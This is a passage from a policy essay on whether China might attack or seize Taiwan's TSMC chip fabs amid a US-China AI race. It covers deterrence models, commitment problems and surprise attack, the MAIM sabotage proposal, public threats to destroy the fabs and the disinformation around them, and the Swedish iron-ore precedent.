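Suppose D falls by 15 a year, and Beijing would accept a war over the fabs only if stopping them cut the ratio by at least 2.5. Attacking would then make sense this year or next year but not the year after, which would give Beijing a preventive reason to attack. The table keeps the starting stocks of chips fixed. In practice the American stock would grow while China waited, so attacking would stop making sense sooner.

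China's incentive to hurry also depends on how fast D falls. Each year of waiting reduces China's gain by about 0.6 when D falls by 15 a year, but by only 0.2 when D falls by 5. Fast onshoring therefore gives China more reason to hurry than slow onshoring does, but removes that reason within a few years, while slow onshoring leaves the fabs a tempting target for much longer.

Chips are only one of several reasons people think a window for action is closing. Defense Priorities warned in 2024 that American efforts to strengthen deterrence might themselves encourage Beijing to use force before its prospects got worse. In their 2024 book, McKinney and Harris listed a closing window among four variables that could end China's patience, along with the end of the silicon shield. Barnett (2022), in *Preventing a US-China war as a policy priority*, mentions models in which China's relative power peaks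 by the mid-2030s and then declines because its population is ageing. That conflicts with Thompson's view that time was on China's side until AI changed the calculation. China's choice would depend on how Beijing itself sees the trend, and outsiders can only guess at that.

### Why a promise might not keep the peace

Washington could in principle persuade Beijing to wait, for example by promising to share the benefits of AI or never to use its lead against China. James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" explains why such promises can fail. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting. But if one side is growing stronger, nothing obliges it to keep the deal once it is strong, and the weakening side knows this. Fearon called this a commitment problem. He also thought it could arise over strategic territory,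 which gives whoever holds it more power in the next dispute, and Taiwan's fabs fit that description fairly well.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, generalized the argument in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). He concluded that the danger comes from shifts in power that are large and fast compared with what the two sides would save by not fighting. In a simplified version, China could get W₁ by fighting now or W₂ by fighting later, and the United States can hand over at most T today. China attacks if W₁ > T + W₂. With W₁ = 50, W₂ = 20 and T = 25, it attacks, because waiting brings only 45. If the shift were slower and W₂ were 30, it would wait.

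This helps make sense of Thompson's proposal that the United States let China buy the best Nvidia chips and let Huawei and other Chinese companies manufacture at TSMC. Delivered chips are a concession that Washington cannot take back, unlike a promise. This access would also make China dependent on Taiwan again. Suppose China could buy 10 more units a year from Taiwan in the example. With the fabs running, it would have 105 units after three years, and the ratio would be 4.8. If the fabs stopped, it would have 72, and the ratio would be 3.2. China would therefore gain 1.6 from stopping them, the same as if the United States had halved its own dependence.

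The drawback is that China would have 40 percent more compute than it otherwise would. Thompson accepts that this would "unleash" China in AI, and that some of his proposals are distasteful or even dangerous. He would also tighten the ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China, so that Chinese fabs stayed too weak to replace TSMC. But Beijing could tell its companies to keep buying Chinese chips, and then its dependence on Taiwan would hardly change.

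Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opposed selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China at Davos in January 2026, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amodei worried about what China would do with the chips, and Thompson about what it might do if it could not get them. Both concerns can be right, and the choice between them depends on how close one thinks Beijing is to attacking. If it is nowhere near, selling the chips gives China more compute without making an attack less likely.

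### Surprise and false alarms

China could also have a reason to strike early. If Taiwan or the United States plans to disable the fabs when an invasion begins, China's chance of capturing them intact depends partly on how much warning the defenders get.

Suppose surprise raises China's chance of capturing working fabs from 0.1 to 0.5, and the fabs are worth 40 to it. Surprise is then worth 0.4 × 40 = 16. With a political gain of 65 and war losses of 80, China's expected net gain from attacking is −11 if the defenders have warning and +5 if they don't. It would attack only if it expected to catch them unprepared. China might also worry that the defenders would disable the fabs before its planned attack date. If it put that chance at 0.5, waiting would reduce the expected value of surprise by half, or 8.

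The defenders also have a reason to act early. Suppose Washington controls the fabs, receives a warning of an attack, and judges outcomes by the ratio in the first example. If it permanently disables the fabs, the ratio will be 3.2 whether or not the warning was right. If it waits and the warning was false, the ratio will be 6.7. If it waits and the attack is real, China has a 50 percent chance of capturing the fabs, which gives an average ratio of 1.9. Disabling the fabs is therefore the better choice if the chance that the attack is real exceeds 73 percent. If surprise gave China no advantage and its chance of capture stayed at 10 percent, that threshold would be 93 percent, so the advantage of surprise makes Washington more willing to risk destroying the fabs over a false alarm. Taiwan would probably wait longer, since it would lose the core of its economy.

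In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling described a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether a small initial danger could grow in this way between two rational players because each is afraid of the other's fear. In the Taiwan case, defenders who lower their threshold for disabling the fabs give Beijing more reason to rush the fabs, and Chinese preparations to do so give the defenders more reason to lower the threshold again.

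Better warning helps only up to a point. In his 1960 book *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling pointed out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. More money can reduce both errors, but on a given budget, reducing one generally increases the other. The automatic trigger that McKinney and Harris proposed would face the same trade-off.

Reversible shutdowns make false alarms much less damaging. If a mistake meant losing only a month of Taiwanese chips, the 73 percent threshold would drop to about 7 percent. Washington would then stop the fabs on quite weak warnings, and it would often be wrong. Beijing could mistake a shutdown for a sign that Washington expected war. It could also hold military exercises to provoke a shutdown and gain on the United States without a war, because in the example the United States loses 7.5 units for each month the fabs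 are stopped and China loses less than 0.1.

Schelling's answer to the nuclear version of the problem was to protect both sides' weapons so that either side could still retaliate after a first strike. The equivalent for fabs would be a way to disable them even after a surprise attack. If China's chance of capturing them intact were 0.1 with or without surprise, surprise would give it no advantage, and the defenders could wait until they were sure of an attack. Whether any method is that reliable depends on the machines, the communications and the staff.

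Preemptive wars have been rare. In 1995, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three wars between states since 1816 that began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. He thought leaders usually hold back because attacking first is politically damaging. His finding is some evidence that Chinese commanders wouldn't start a war just because they feared for the fabs, but it covers only decisions to go to war. A government might hesitate less to disable a factory on friendly soil, which is a much smaller step than invading a country.

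Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have gone to war because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But governments have also decided against preventive attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but let it continue.

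### Mutual sabotage of AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* is best known for a proposal that treats preventive attacks as a source of stability. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. Each state would expect this, so none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the situation, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend.

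*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of possible actions that rises from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, missile strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Chip factories appear under covert sabotage, where insiders might tamper with production. The paper says missiles would probably be unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that governments make the ladder clear to one another, build data centers away from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

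Attacking Taiwan's fabs would fit this plan badly. It would cut off chips for phones, cars and ordinary AI services as well as for any dangerous project, so the attacker could not limit the damage as inspections are meant to allow. It would also be one-sided, because Taiwan's advanced fabs supply mainly one of the two countries, while both have data centers that the other could sabotage. Taiwan, which is not racing for superintelligence, would suffer most.

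Destroying fabs also erodes a lead slowly. In the example, the American lead is 6.7 when the fabs stop, 5.5 after six months and 4.8 after a year. If Beijing thought an American company was months from a decisive breakthrough, destroying the fabs would come too late, and Beijing would have more reason to attack the data centers. Destroying fabs makes most sense for a government that fears a lead built up over years. This further limits when Beijing would attack them, because it would have to take AI seriously enough to risk a war well before the breakthrough.

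Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks are. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself, because anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should expect rivals to intervene before the United States gets it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of what makes such attacks more or less likely, Burdette and Demelash see much less danger than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do.

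In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND essay collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller points out a problem with deterring sabotage. Some attacks on AI targets, among which he includes chip foundries, would risk few troops and little money. Making an attack unlikely to succeed does little to discourage it if the attacker would lose little by failing. Threatening to retaliate doesn't work well either if nobody can prove who was responsible. An unexplained fire or contaminated chemicals in a Taiwanese fab could therefore be harder to deter than an invasion.

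Others want to reduce the reward for attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to the MAIM proposal, favors mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, likewise advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, whether or not the country wins the race. Spreading chip production across several countries would be one way to add resilience, though it would also create the closing window described above.

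### Why Beijing might leave the fabs alone

A war over Taiwan would put China's own chip factories at risk. Mueller expects that either power might threaten or attack the other's AI sector in such a war. If American strikes or sabotage stopped all of China's chip production at the start of the three years in the example, China would be stuck at 30 units and the United States would have 230. The ratio would be 7.7, worse for China than if it had left Taiwan's fabs alone. Stopping half of China's production would raise the ratio to 4.5 and erase more than a third of China's gain from destroying Taiwan's fabs. The United States might hesitate to bomb the mainland of a nuclear power, but China could not count on that after destroying the source of America's chips. Covert sabotage would be a less dangerous way to hit back.

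Existing chips also limit China's gain. In the example, the United States keeps its 200 units, which preserves much of its lead. If both countries had started with only a quarter as many chips, the ratio after three years would be 1.6 instead of 3.2. China therefore gains most from stopping the fabs when new chips make up most of the world's supply, as they do while companies are expanding their data centers quickly.

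The advantage would also be temporary if the West rebuilt. The West has most of the firms that supply fabs with tools and materials, and China cannot easily replace them. If American supply recovered completely after three years, the ratio would be back up to about 4.6 by the sixth year, compared with 6.7 if the fabs had never stopped. China would have reduced its disadvantage for several years, but it would also have faced a war, sanctions and any American retaliation against its own industry. A leader might still want those years if he believed the AI race would be decided within them.

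Chinese leaders may not believe that. In August 2025 Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought it debatable whether Xi expected AGI soon. China seemed more interested in using AI in robots and other applications, and its researchers were also trying approaches other than large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warned that faster progress in American laboratories, further export controls and rhetoric in Washington could change Beijing's mind. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China still did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They find it hard to imagine either power starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they see a possible exception, which they compare to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to keep its rival from gaining an advantage. They also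 think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Beijing might also think that an American lead would not be decisive. Fearon argues in the RAND collection that even a country with AGI could not safely invade or dominate a nuclear power. He argues that better missile defenses would not stop warheads smuggled into that country's cities, and that a plan to destroy every enemy weapon at once would depend on a huge number of untested steps going right. If he is correct, China's nuclear weapons already protect it from the worst consequences of falling behind, and R in the deterrence sum should be small. He concludes that neither side has enough to fear to justify a preemptive attack.

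Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* adds that uncertainty about what AGI can do might make leaders more afraid of a rival getting it first, or unwilling to take great risks over a danger they cannot measure. Mueller also suggests that China could be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first and then trying to put it to better use. Spying on American laboratories would then be more useful to Beijing than attacking Taiwan's fabs, because losing the chips would slow the research it hoped to copy.

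## Threats on the public record and how governments answered them

Whether a denial threat works depends on what Chinese leaders believe, but outsiders mostly have to rely on public statements. Since late 2021, Chinese, Taiwanese and American speakers have said a good deal about destroying TSMC's factories. Their statements show what each speaker wanted others to hear, but they are poor evidence of what leaders believe or what armed forces have planned, because a government with a secret plan to disable the factories would probably deny it in the same words as a government without one.

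It also matters who would destroy the fabs. An owner's threat comes from Taiwan's government or TSMC, and the side making it would bear much of the loss. A protector's threat comes from the United States, which Taiwan counts on for help against an invasion. McKinney and Harris proposed an owner's threat with American support, but most of the public dispute since then has been about a protector's threat.

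| Date | Speaker | Position at the time | What the speaker said about the fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chen Ming-tong | Taiwan's security chief | Nobody needs to destroy them, because they would stop without foreign supplies |
| March 2023 | Robert O'Brien | Former US national security adviser | The United States and its allies would never let China have them |
| May 2023 | Seth Moulton | US congressman | Threatening to blow them up is one idea under debate |
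| May 2023 | Chiu Kuo-cheng | Taiwan's defense minister | Taiwan's forces would not tolerate anyone bombing them |
| 2023 and 2024 | Elbridge Colby | Strategist outside government | Disable or destroy them if China is taking over Taiwan |
| May 2024 | Wu Cheng-wen | Taiwan's technology minister | Someone could shut off the machines remotely |

O'Brien and Colby held no government post when they spoke in favor of using force to keep the fabs from China. No Taiwanese official in the table threatened to destroy the fabs.

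### How a proposal for Taiwan became an American plot

The Taiwan Affairs Office, the part of China's cabinet that handles relations with Taiwan, responded to *Broken Nest* on December 23, 2021. An article on its website said that China's pursuit of unification was "definitely not for TSMC", Data Center Dynamics reported. The article quoted the China Times, a Taiwanese newspaper whose owners have extensive interests on the mainland, according to McKinney.

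This fits the view of Sacks and Cliff that politics drives China's claim. But Beijing had reason to make the statement whatever it thought about the fabs. Admitting an interest in them would have suggested to Taiwan that the threat could work, and would have made unification look like an attempt to steal them.

The website's headline said American scholars were urging Taiwan's ruling party to destroy TSMC, which was roughly what McKinney and Harris had proposed. Social media posts soon claimed that the United States would destroy it instead. Robbins (2023), in *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips*, reports that Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found 2,900 items of "suspicious information" from Chinese actors or accounts, beginning in December 2021. Many concerned TSMC, and one message was "The United States will blow up TSMC". Others claimed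 that Washington did not intend to defend Taiwan. The sources disguised their identity, and ordinary users shared the messages without knowing where they came from.

The messages changed with events. In April 2022 they claimed that the United States was "hollowing out" TSMC and would move it to America once the seas near Taiwan became risky. Later that year they claimed that a plane carrying TSMC to the United States had taken off, and that the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had sold the company. The DPP did badly in local elections that November, though Robbins says the reasons may have been unrelated. Legislators discussed the TSMC claims, so the campaign reached mainstream politics. Doublethink Lab's count of the material doesn't measure how many people believed it.

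Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【錯誤】網傳影片「摧毀台積電!美國真的宣布了!美國財政部長葉倫親口確認」?* (2022) examined a video from late September 2022. In it, a machine voice over still photographs claimed that the American treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, had confirmed a decision to destroy TSMC. A post that linked to the video argued that a country willing to blow up the Nord Stream gas pipeline would hardly hesitate to destroy a chip company. The center searched Yellen's recent statements, US government websites and the main news agencies, and found no such statement. A political scientist it consulted traced the rumor to the 2021 journal article, which expressed only its authors' personal opinion.

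### Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC

The best-known Chinese statement in favor of taking the fabs came from a speech by Chen Wenling, chief economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a research group under China's top economic planning agency. She spoke on May 30, 2022, at a forum held by a Renmin University institute, and a nationalist news site posted the speech about a week later. According to The Japan Times (2022), she said "we must seize TSMC", but only if the West imposed "destructive sanctions" on China like those on Russia. McKinney's account leaves out that condition.

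The rest of the speech was about supply chains. According to Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar*, Chen wanted China to find advantages that would scare its opponents and slow their efforts to cut it off. Chinascope, which translates and summarizes Chinese sources, described her message as a refusal to let TSMC move to the United States.

In Chen's scenario, the West cuts China off first and China takes the fabs in response. McKinney sees a similar danger in export controls, which might make Taiwan's fabs look like China's only way to get advanced chips. Chen's remark shows that someone at a state research group was willing to make this argument in public, and that the people running a nationalist site chose to spread it. But no evidence links her view to Xi's.

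### October 2022: evacuation plans and the golden hen

TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had already said in 2022 that "Nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing*. He reasoned that the plants depend on real-time connections with the outside world, so they would stop working without anyone using explosives. His statement was a prediction and did not commit TSMC to any action. It also gave TSMC an argument against both a Chinese seizure and an American bombing, because either would achieve less if the factories would stop on their own.

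On October 7, 2022, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had stepped up its contingency planning for Taiwan after Russia invaded Ukraine. The planning included the possible evacuation of TSMC's engineers. A follow-up the next week, *No need to blow up TSMC in China war*, called the exercise "purely hypothetical". Some former officials wanted Washington to tell China that it would destroy the fabs, but the government had no current plans to consider that. But Taiwan News soon reported that the White House plan covered both evacuating the engineers and destroying the plants.

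On October 12, legislators asked Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, about the report. He told them that TSMC cannot make advanced chips without foreign suppliers such as ASML, so the United States and others could stop production without touching the plants. He said that if China got hold of this golden hen, it would not lay golden eggs. He dismissed the American war games as "just scenarios". The defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that Taiwan's military had never held a war game that involved evacuating TSMC's engineers. Chung's *Taiwan denies US has plan to evacuate chip engineers* reports that defense officials denied there was any "plot".

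Chiu's denial covered only Taiwan's own war games and did not rule out separate planning by Washington. Chen's reply came close to a threat to deny Beijing the fabs. He was telling Beijing to expect foreign suppliers to cut off parts, which would disable the fabs as effectively as bombing them. Taiwan would not have to destroy anything, and no ally would have to attack the island. But foreign governments and companies would have to maintain the cutoff for years after a conquest, and Taiwan could not make them do so.

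### O'Brien's remarks and his clarifications

Robert O'Brien, the last national security adviser of Trump's first term, spoke at a Richard Nixon Foundation event on November 10, 2022. He discussed China taking Taiwan's chip factories intact, "which I don't think we would ever allow", according to Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*. He thought capturing them would give China a stronger monopoly than the OPEC countries have over oil.

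O'Brien went further in Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades*, published on March 13, 2023. He said the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands". He compared the choice to Britain's destruction of the French fleet in 1940, which killed more than 1,000 French sailors after France had surrendered to Germany. Asked whether the plants would really be gone, he replied, "I can't imagine they'd be intact". He did not confirm that a plan existed, though the interviewer thought that a man who had held his office would probably know.

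Chinese state media were already promoting their story of an American plan to destroy Taiwan when the interview appeared. Later in March, Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, gave O'Brien an award. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry responded that the DPP had been "selling Taiwan away".

In Taipei on March 24, O'Brien tried to undo the damage from his earlier threat. FTV News' *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023) reports that he called China the only country threatening to invade Taiwan. He said that the chip industry would not survive a war and that its people did not want to live under a totalitarian government. He was now making a prediction much like Liu's, that the fabs would fail because of the war, without any American having to destroy them.

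Taiwanese officials said that Semafor had distorted O'Brien's remarks and that he had said only that the plants would hardly survive intact, according to a Liberty Times report summarized by Lin, a contributor to the Taiwanese fact-checking site Cofacts. Their defense fits that remark but not his phrase "never going to let," which describes a decision. The comparison with the French fleet also makes sense only if someone deliberately destroys the plants.

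### Moulton, Chiu and an edited video

That May, Seth Moulton raised the idea of warning China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. His remark caused a larger row than O'Brien's, though he had been more careful. FTV News' *Congressman’s ‘bomb TSMC’ remarks taken out of context* (2023) quotes him as saying that he was "just throwing that out" as an example of the debate, that it was not necessarily the best strategy, and that the Taiwanese really didn't like the idea. When Flournoy objected, he replied, "I'm not promoting the idea", but said American policymakers were debating it.

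A clip of Moulton's remark that left out his disclaimer spread on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, under a title about bombing TSMC to contain the mainland. Taiwan News also omitted the disclaimer and reported the remark as a suggestion that Washington should issue the warning. Moulton told Taiwan's Central News Agency on May 11 that the Chinese Communist Party had "selectively clipped" the video, according to Focus Taiwan's *Remarks about blowing up TSMC 'selectively clipped'* (2023).

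Chiu, still defense minister, had answered on May 8 that anyone who wanted to bomb a facility in Taiwan, even for defensive purposes, had gone beyond the norms of defense. He added that Taiwan's armed forces are responsible for protecting the island's people and strategic resources and would not tolerate such a bombing. The premier, Chen Chien-jen, criticized the editing of the clip and asked journalists to check the facts before reporting. Opposition legislator Hung Mong-kai asked why anyone would destroy TSMC in a conflict, and compared doing so to treating the possession of a precious jade as a crime.

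In the online magazine New Bloom, Hioe (2023) argued that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war, that Taiwan would resist it militarily, and that views such as Moulton's ignore Taiwan's ability to decide for itself. Hioe also expected the opposition to use Moulton's remark against the government.

Moulton argued that building fabs in America could also make war more likely, because China would conclude that Washington would not defend Taiwan once it stopped depending on the island for chips. A denial threat could give China much the same impression, because it suggests that Washington cares more about keeping the fabs from China than about saving Taiwan.

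### From Colby's posts to his confirmation hearing

Elbridge Colby went further than Moulton or O'Brien by arguing that Taiwan should not have the final say over destroying its fabs. In 2023 he wrote that this was "not just a Taiwanese decision" because the fabs were too important to everyone else. In 2024 he wrote that "Disabling or destroying TSMC is table stakes if China is taking over Taiwan", and that losing the company would then be the least of Taiwan's problems. Data Center Dynamics collected these posts after Trump nominated him.

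Colby also warned that if Taiwan did not show itself willing to destroy TSMC, China would see a lack of resolve and become more likely to invade, according to Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*. But Beijing could draw the opposite conclusion, because a government that prepares to demolish its main industry may look as if it expects to lose. Chiu's refusal to let anyone bomb the fabs could be a sign that he meant to hold the island.

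Taiwan came closest to a threat of its own in May 2024. Bloomberg had reported that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced chip machines remotely, and a legislator asked the new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about it. Wu replied that smart machines connected to the internet, including chip tools, can be shut off remotely during a conflict, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). China escalated its military exercises around the island the same week. Wu was answering a question about what the machines can do, and he did not say who would shut them off or when. McKinney's reading of the remark as a sign that Taiwan had adopted a modified version of his idea therefore seems too strong.

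That July, while running for president, Trump told Bloomberg that Beijing would hesitate to bomb Taiwan because "they don't want to lose all those chip plants". This is the first version of the silicon shield, in which China's own interest in the fabs protects the island. McKinney thought Trump might be overstating how much Xi cares about the fabs.

Beijing used Colby's nomination against both Washington and Taipei. On January 15, 2025, Chen Binhua, a spokesman for the Taiwan Affairs Office, said that some Americans saw TSMC as meat on a chopping block, to be destroyed if they could not have it. He called this a warning that relying on the United States would harm Taiwan, according to *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Colby had written the posts under his own name, so this time Chinese propaganda did not need to invent an American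 threat.

Colby told his Senate confirmation hearing that March that Taiwan's fall to China "would be a disaster for American interests", Taipei Times (2025) reported. He repeated his view that Taiwan was not "existential" for the United States, and he wanted Taiwan to spend much more on defense, closer to 10 percent of its GDP. His written answers on Taiwan, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Elbridge Colby*, focus on making an invasion fail and do not mention the chip plants. He also opposed an explicit promise to defend Taiwan there, because it could inflame relations with Beijing and seem to reward Taiwan's slow progress on defense. The risk of inflaming relations with Beijing would also count against a public threat to blow up the fabs.

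Colby has since taken office. By March 2026 he was telling reporters or lawmakers that arms sales were an important part of the administration's policies, according to Taipei Times (2026). His public statements in office do not show whether he has changed his mind about the fabs or thinks officials should not discuss such plans.

### Beijing's message in 2026

Chinese officials have also described TSMC's expansion in the United States as destroying Taiwan's chip industry, through relocation rather than attack. At a press conference on January 21, 2026, a reporter asked the Taiwan Affairs Office about President Lai Ching-te's hope that TSMC would establish itself in the United States for the long term. The office replied that Lai's government would go as far as "destroying the roots of Taiwan's industry" to win foreign support for independence, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan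 Affairs Office*.

In August a Beijing-based social media account that covers Taiwan affairs discussed what should happen to TSMC after unification. *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒, lists three guarantees the account wanted China to offer: TSMC would keep control of its business and technology, it would gain access to the mainland's huge market, and smaller suppliers and service firms would share in the growth.

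The account does not speak for the government, so its proposals are weak evidence of official plans. They show that some commentators in Beijing imagine a working TSMC under Chinese rule, a hope that a denial threat is meant to destroy. This is compatible with the claim that unification is "definitely not for TSMC", since China could want the island for political reasons and still plan to run the fabs. But the account also credits Taiwan's chip industry with long research and global cooperation, and foreign suppliers could end that cooperation whatever Beijing guaranteed.

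The Taiwanese outlet opens its report by stating that the American side has declared since 2021 that it would destroy TSMC in an invasion. In 2021, two scholars had proposed that Taiwan do it. The report later describes this proposal correctly, but its opening still confuses a Taiwanese threat with an American one, nearly five years after the proposal.

Goldstein reported in November 2026 that officials in Taipei had been telling American foreign policy experts that "Taiwan is indispensable". They were appealing to the second version of the silicon shield, in which the United States defends the island because it needs the chips. A threat to destroy the fabs would be hard to reconcile with that appeal, since Taiwan would be asking Washington to protect factories that it was preparing to wreck.

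### Why the protector's threat strained trust

The United States would lose less than Taiwan if the fabs were destroyed, so Beijing may find an American threat to destroy them easier to believe than a Taiwanese one. But people in Taiwan would hear the threat too, and would conclude that Washington is thinking about what to do after the island falls. Washington's refusal to say whether it would defend Taiwan makes this worse, because a public threat to bomb the fabs would commit it to destroying them without any promise to defend the island.

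The American speakers also left the timing unclear. The threat Moulton described would follow an invasion, Colby's would apply once China was taking over, and O'Brien's comparison with the French fleet suggests a strike after surrender. If American forces struck while Taiwan was still fighting, they would be attacking the side they were supposed to help, and Chiu's statement suggests that Taiwan might not cooperate. After a surrender, Taiwan's forces could no longer object. Beijing might plan for the earliest of these times, which would give it more reason to try to seize the factories at the start of a war.

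Taiwanese doubts about American reliability predate the argument over the fabs. Hioe (2025) links them to Trump's first term, when his comments suggested that he might trade Taiwan away in a deal with China. Colby's posts caused alarm and anger in Taiwan and gave doubters more to cite. Hioe also suspected that the demand for 10 percent of GDP, which Taiwan could not meet, might serve as a pretext for abandoning the island. The Stimson Center warned in 2026 that much of the rhetoric about Taiwan's chips risks straining relations with the United States.

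The strain is easier to find in Taiwan's public debate than in dealings between the two governments. Tsai honored O'Brien within weeks of his remarks, her premier blamed the editing of Moulton's clip, and Taiwan has kept buying American weapons. Polls found the public evenly split over whether American troops would come to Taiwan's defense, which does not suggest a sudden collapse of trust, though the polls did not cover the fabs. But Taiwan's government had good reason to play down any quarrel, because it depends on Washington and a visible rift would help Beijing.

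## Earlier threats to destroy ore mines and oil fields

Public statements reveal little about what leaders privately planned. Older cases can reveal more because the archives have opened and, in one case, the defenders carried out the demolition. During the Second World War, Sweden threatened to disable the iron mines that supplied Germany, and Dutch forces blew up oil installations in the East Indies as the Japanese closed in. In the early Cold War, American and British officials secretly planned to disable Middle Eastern oil fields if the Soviet Union invaded.

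### Swedish iron ore

Swedish ore was about 60 percent iron, twice as rich as Germany's own, and German arms makers needed low-phosphorus ore that they could only import. When the war cut off a third of Germany's ore supply in 1939, Swedish ore became essential. It was shipped through Luleå on the Baltic and, when that port froze, through Narvik in Norway.

Sweden made its threat in trade talks. *Sweden's Foreign Policy Toward Nazi Germany During World War II* (Saxonberg, 1984) describes how Gunnar Hägglöf, who ran the commercial department of the Swedish foreign ministry, warned German delegations several times that an invasion would cost them the ore. Even if Sweden could not destroy the mines quickly, it could blow up their power stations in moments. McKinney and Harris treat this as a precedent for threatening Taiwan's fabs, but they cite only a 1960 article by Hägglöf himself, who had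 reason to remember his warnings as effective.

The threat became public. In February 1942, when many Swedes expected an attack, *Swedes Prepare* (1942), a cable from London in New Zealand's Evening Post, reported that plans to destroy iron mines were ready. It said Sweden was preparing openly to show that an invasion would need large forces.

Germany never invaded Sweden, but the threat to destroy the mines deterred it only if it would otherwise have invaded. Saxonberg reproduces a German document that planned the occupation of Luleå, the ore railway and the northern mines, and notes that the planners removed Sweden from their list on March 1, 1940. Gilmour (2025), in *Justifiable caution*, found no evidence of a German plan to invade Sweden that year. In his account, military planners wanted to ask Sweden to admit a small force to secure the railway, without occupying the country. Gilmour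 thinks Germany got what it wanted from Sweden by making military threats, which left its divisions free for the attack on France. A German general drew up a plan to attack Sweden in 1943, in case the Allies landed in Scandinavia, but the army soon sent the necessary troops elsewhere.

Trade explains more of Germany's restraint. In April 1940 Germany told Sweden that it could keep its independence only through friendly neutrality and full delivery of goods. The World Economic Forum's *The economics of neutral countries during World War 2* (2019) likewise attributes neutral states' survival to economic concessions that the warring powers valued. An invasion would have endangered ore that Germany was already buying. Sweden also let German soldiers cross its territory, and *Lessons from Small-State Deterrence* (Nickels, 2025) concludes that it was probably better at appeasing the warring powers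 than at deterring them.

Two other facts are evidence against the threat being the main reason Germany did not invade Sweden. Germany's dependence on Swedish ore fell sharply after it captured the French mines in 1940, which should have weakened the threat, yet it did not invade. And in 1942 the American minister in Stockholm sent a long telegram on Sweden's defenses, *The Minister in Sweden (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, that did not mention the mines, though he had reason to list anything that might deter Germany. Johnson reported that his military attaché thought 20 first-line German divisions with full air support could conquer Sweden in three months, while Swedish officers put the number at 30 to 35. He expected Germany to keep trading because the trade was so useful to it. Germany also needed those divisions in Russia.

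Sweden's threat to destroy its mines probably still helped a little, by making trade look like the only reliable way to get the ore. In the deterrence calculation used earlier, the threat lowered p, the attacker's chance of capturing the resource in working order, while Sweden's exports gave Germany something to lose. Taiwan can make a similar threat more easily than it can offer similar trade, because American export controls limit which chips China may buy from it.

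Officials in both Britain and Germany considered attacking Sweden's ore mines. According to Gilmour, a British diplomat told a Swedish negotiator in April 1939, "I'm afraid that we have to destroy your mines." Early in 1940, Britain and France planned to land at Narvik and advance to the mines, on the pretext of helping Finland against the Soviet Union. *Operation Paul* (Hore, 2017) describes a Royal Navy plan to attack Luleå that might have brought Sweden into the war against the Allies. Germany's military intelligence service proposed sabotaging the mines, the railway and their power supply if the Allies landed in Norway. Hitler rejected the idea because it might have given away his own plan to invade Norway, and decided instead to press Sweden to guard the sites better.

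Hägglöf's threat could not have deterred the British, because they wanted the ore to stop flowing. China would be in a similar position if it wanted to cut American AI companies off from Taiwan's chips. In Sweden's case, the danger passed when Germany occupied Norway and made the mines much harder for the Allies to reach.

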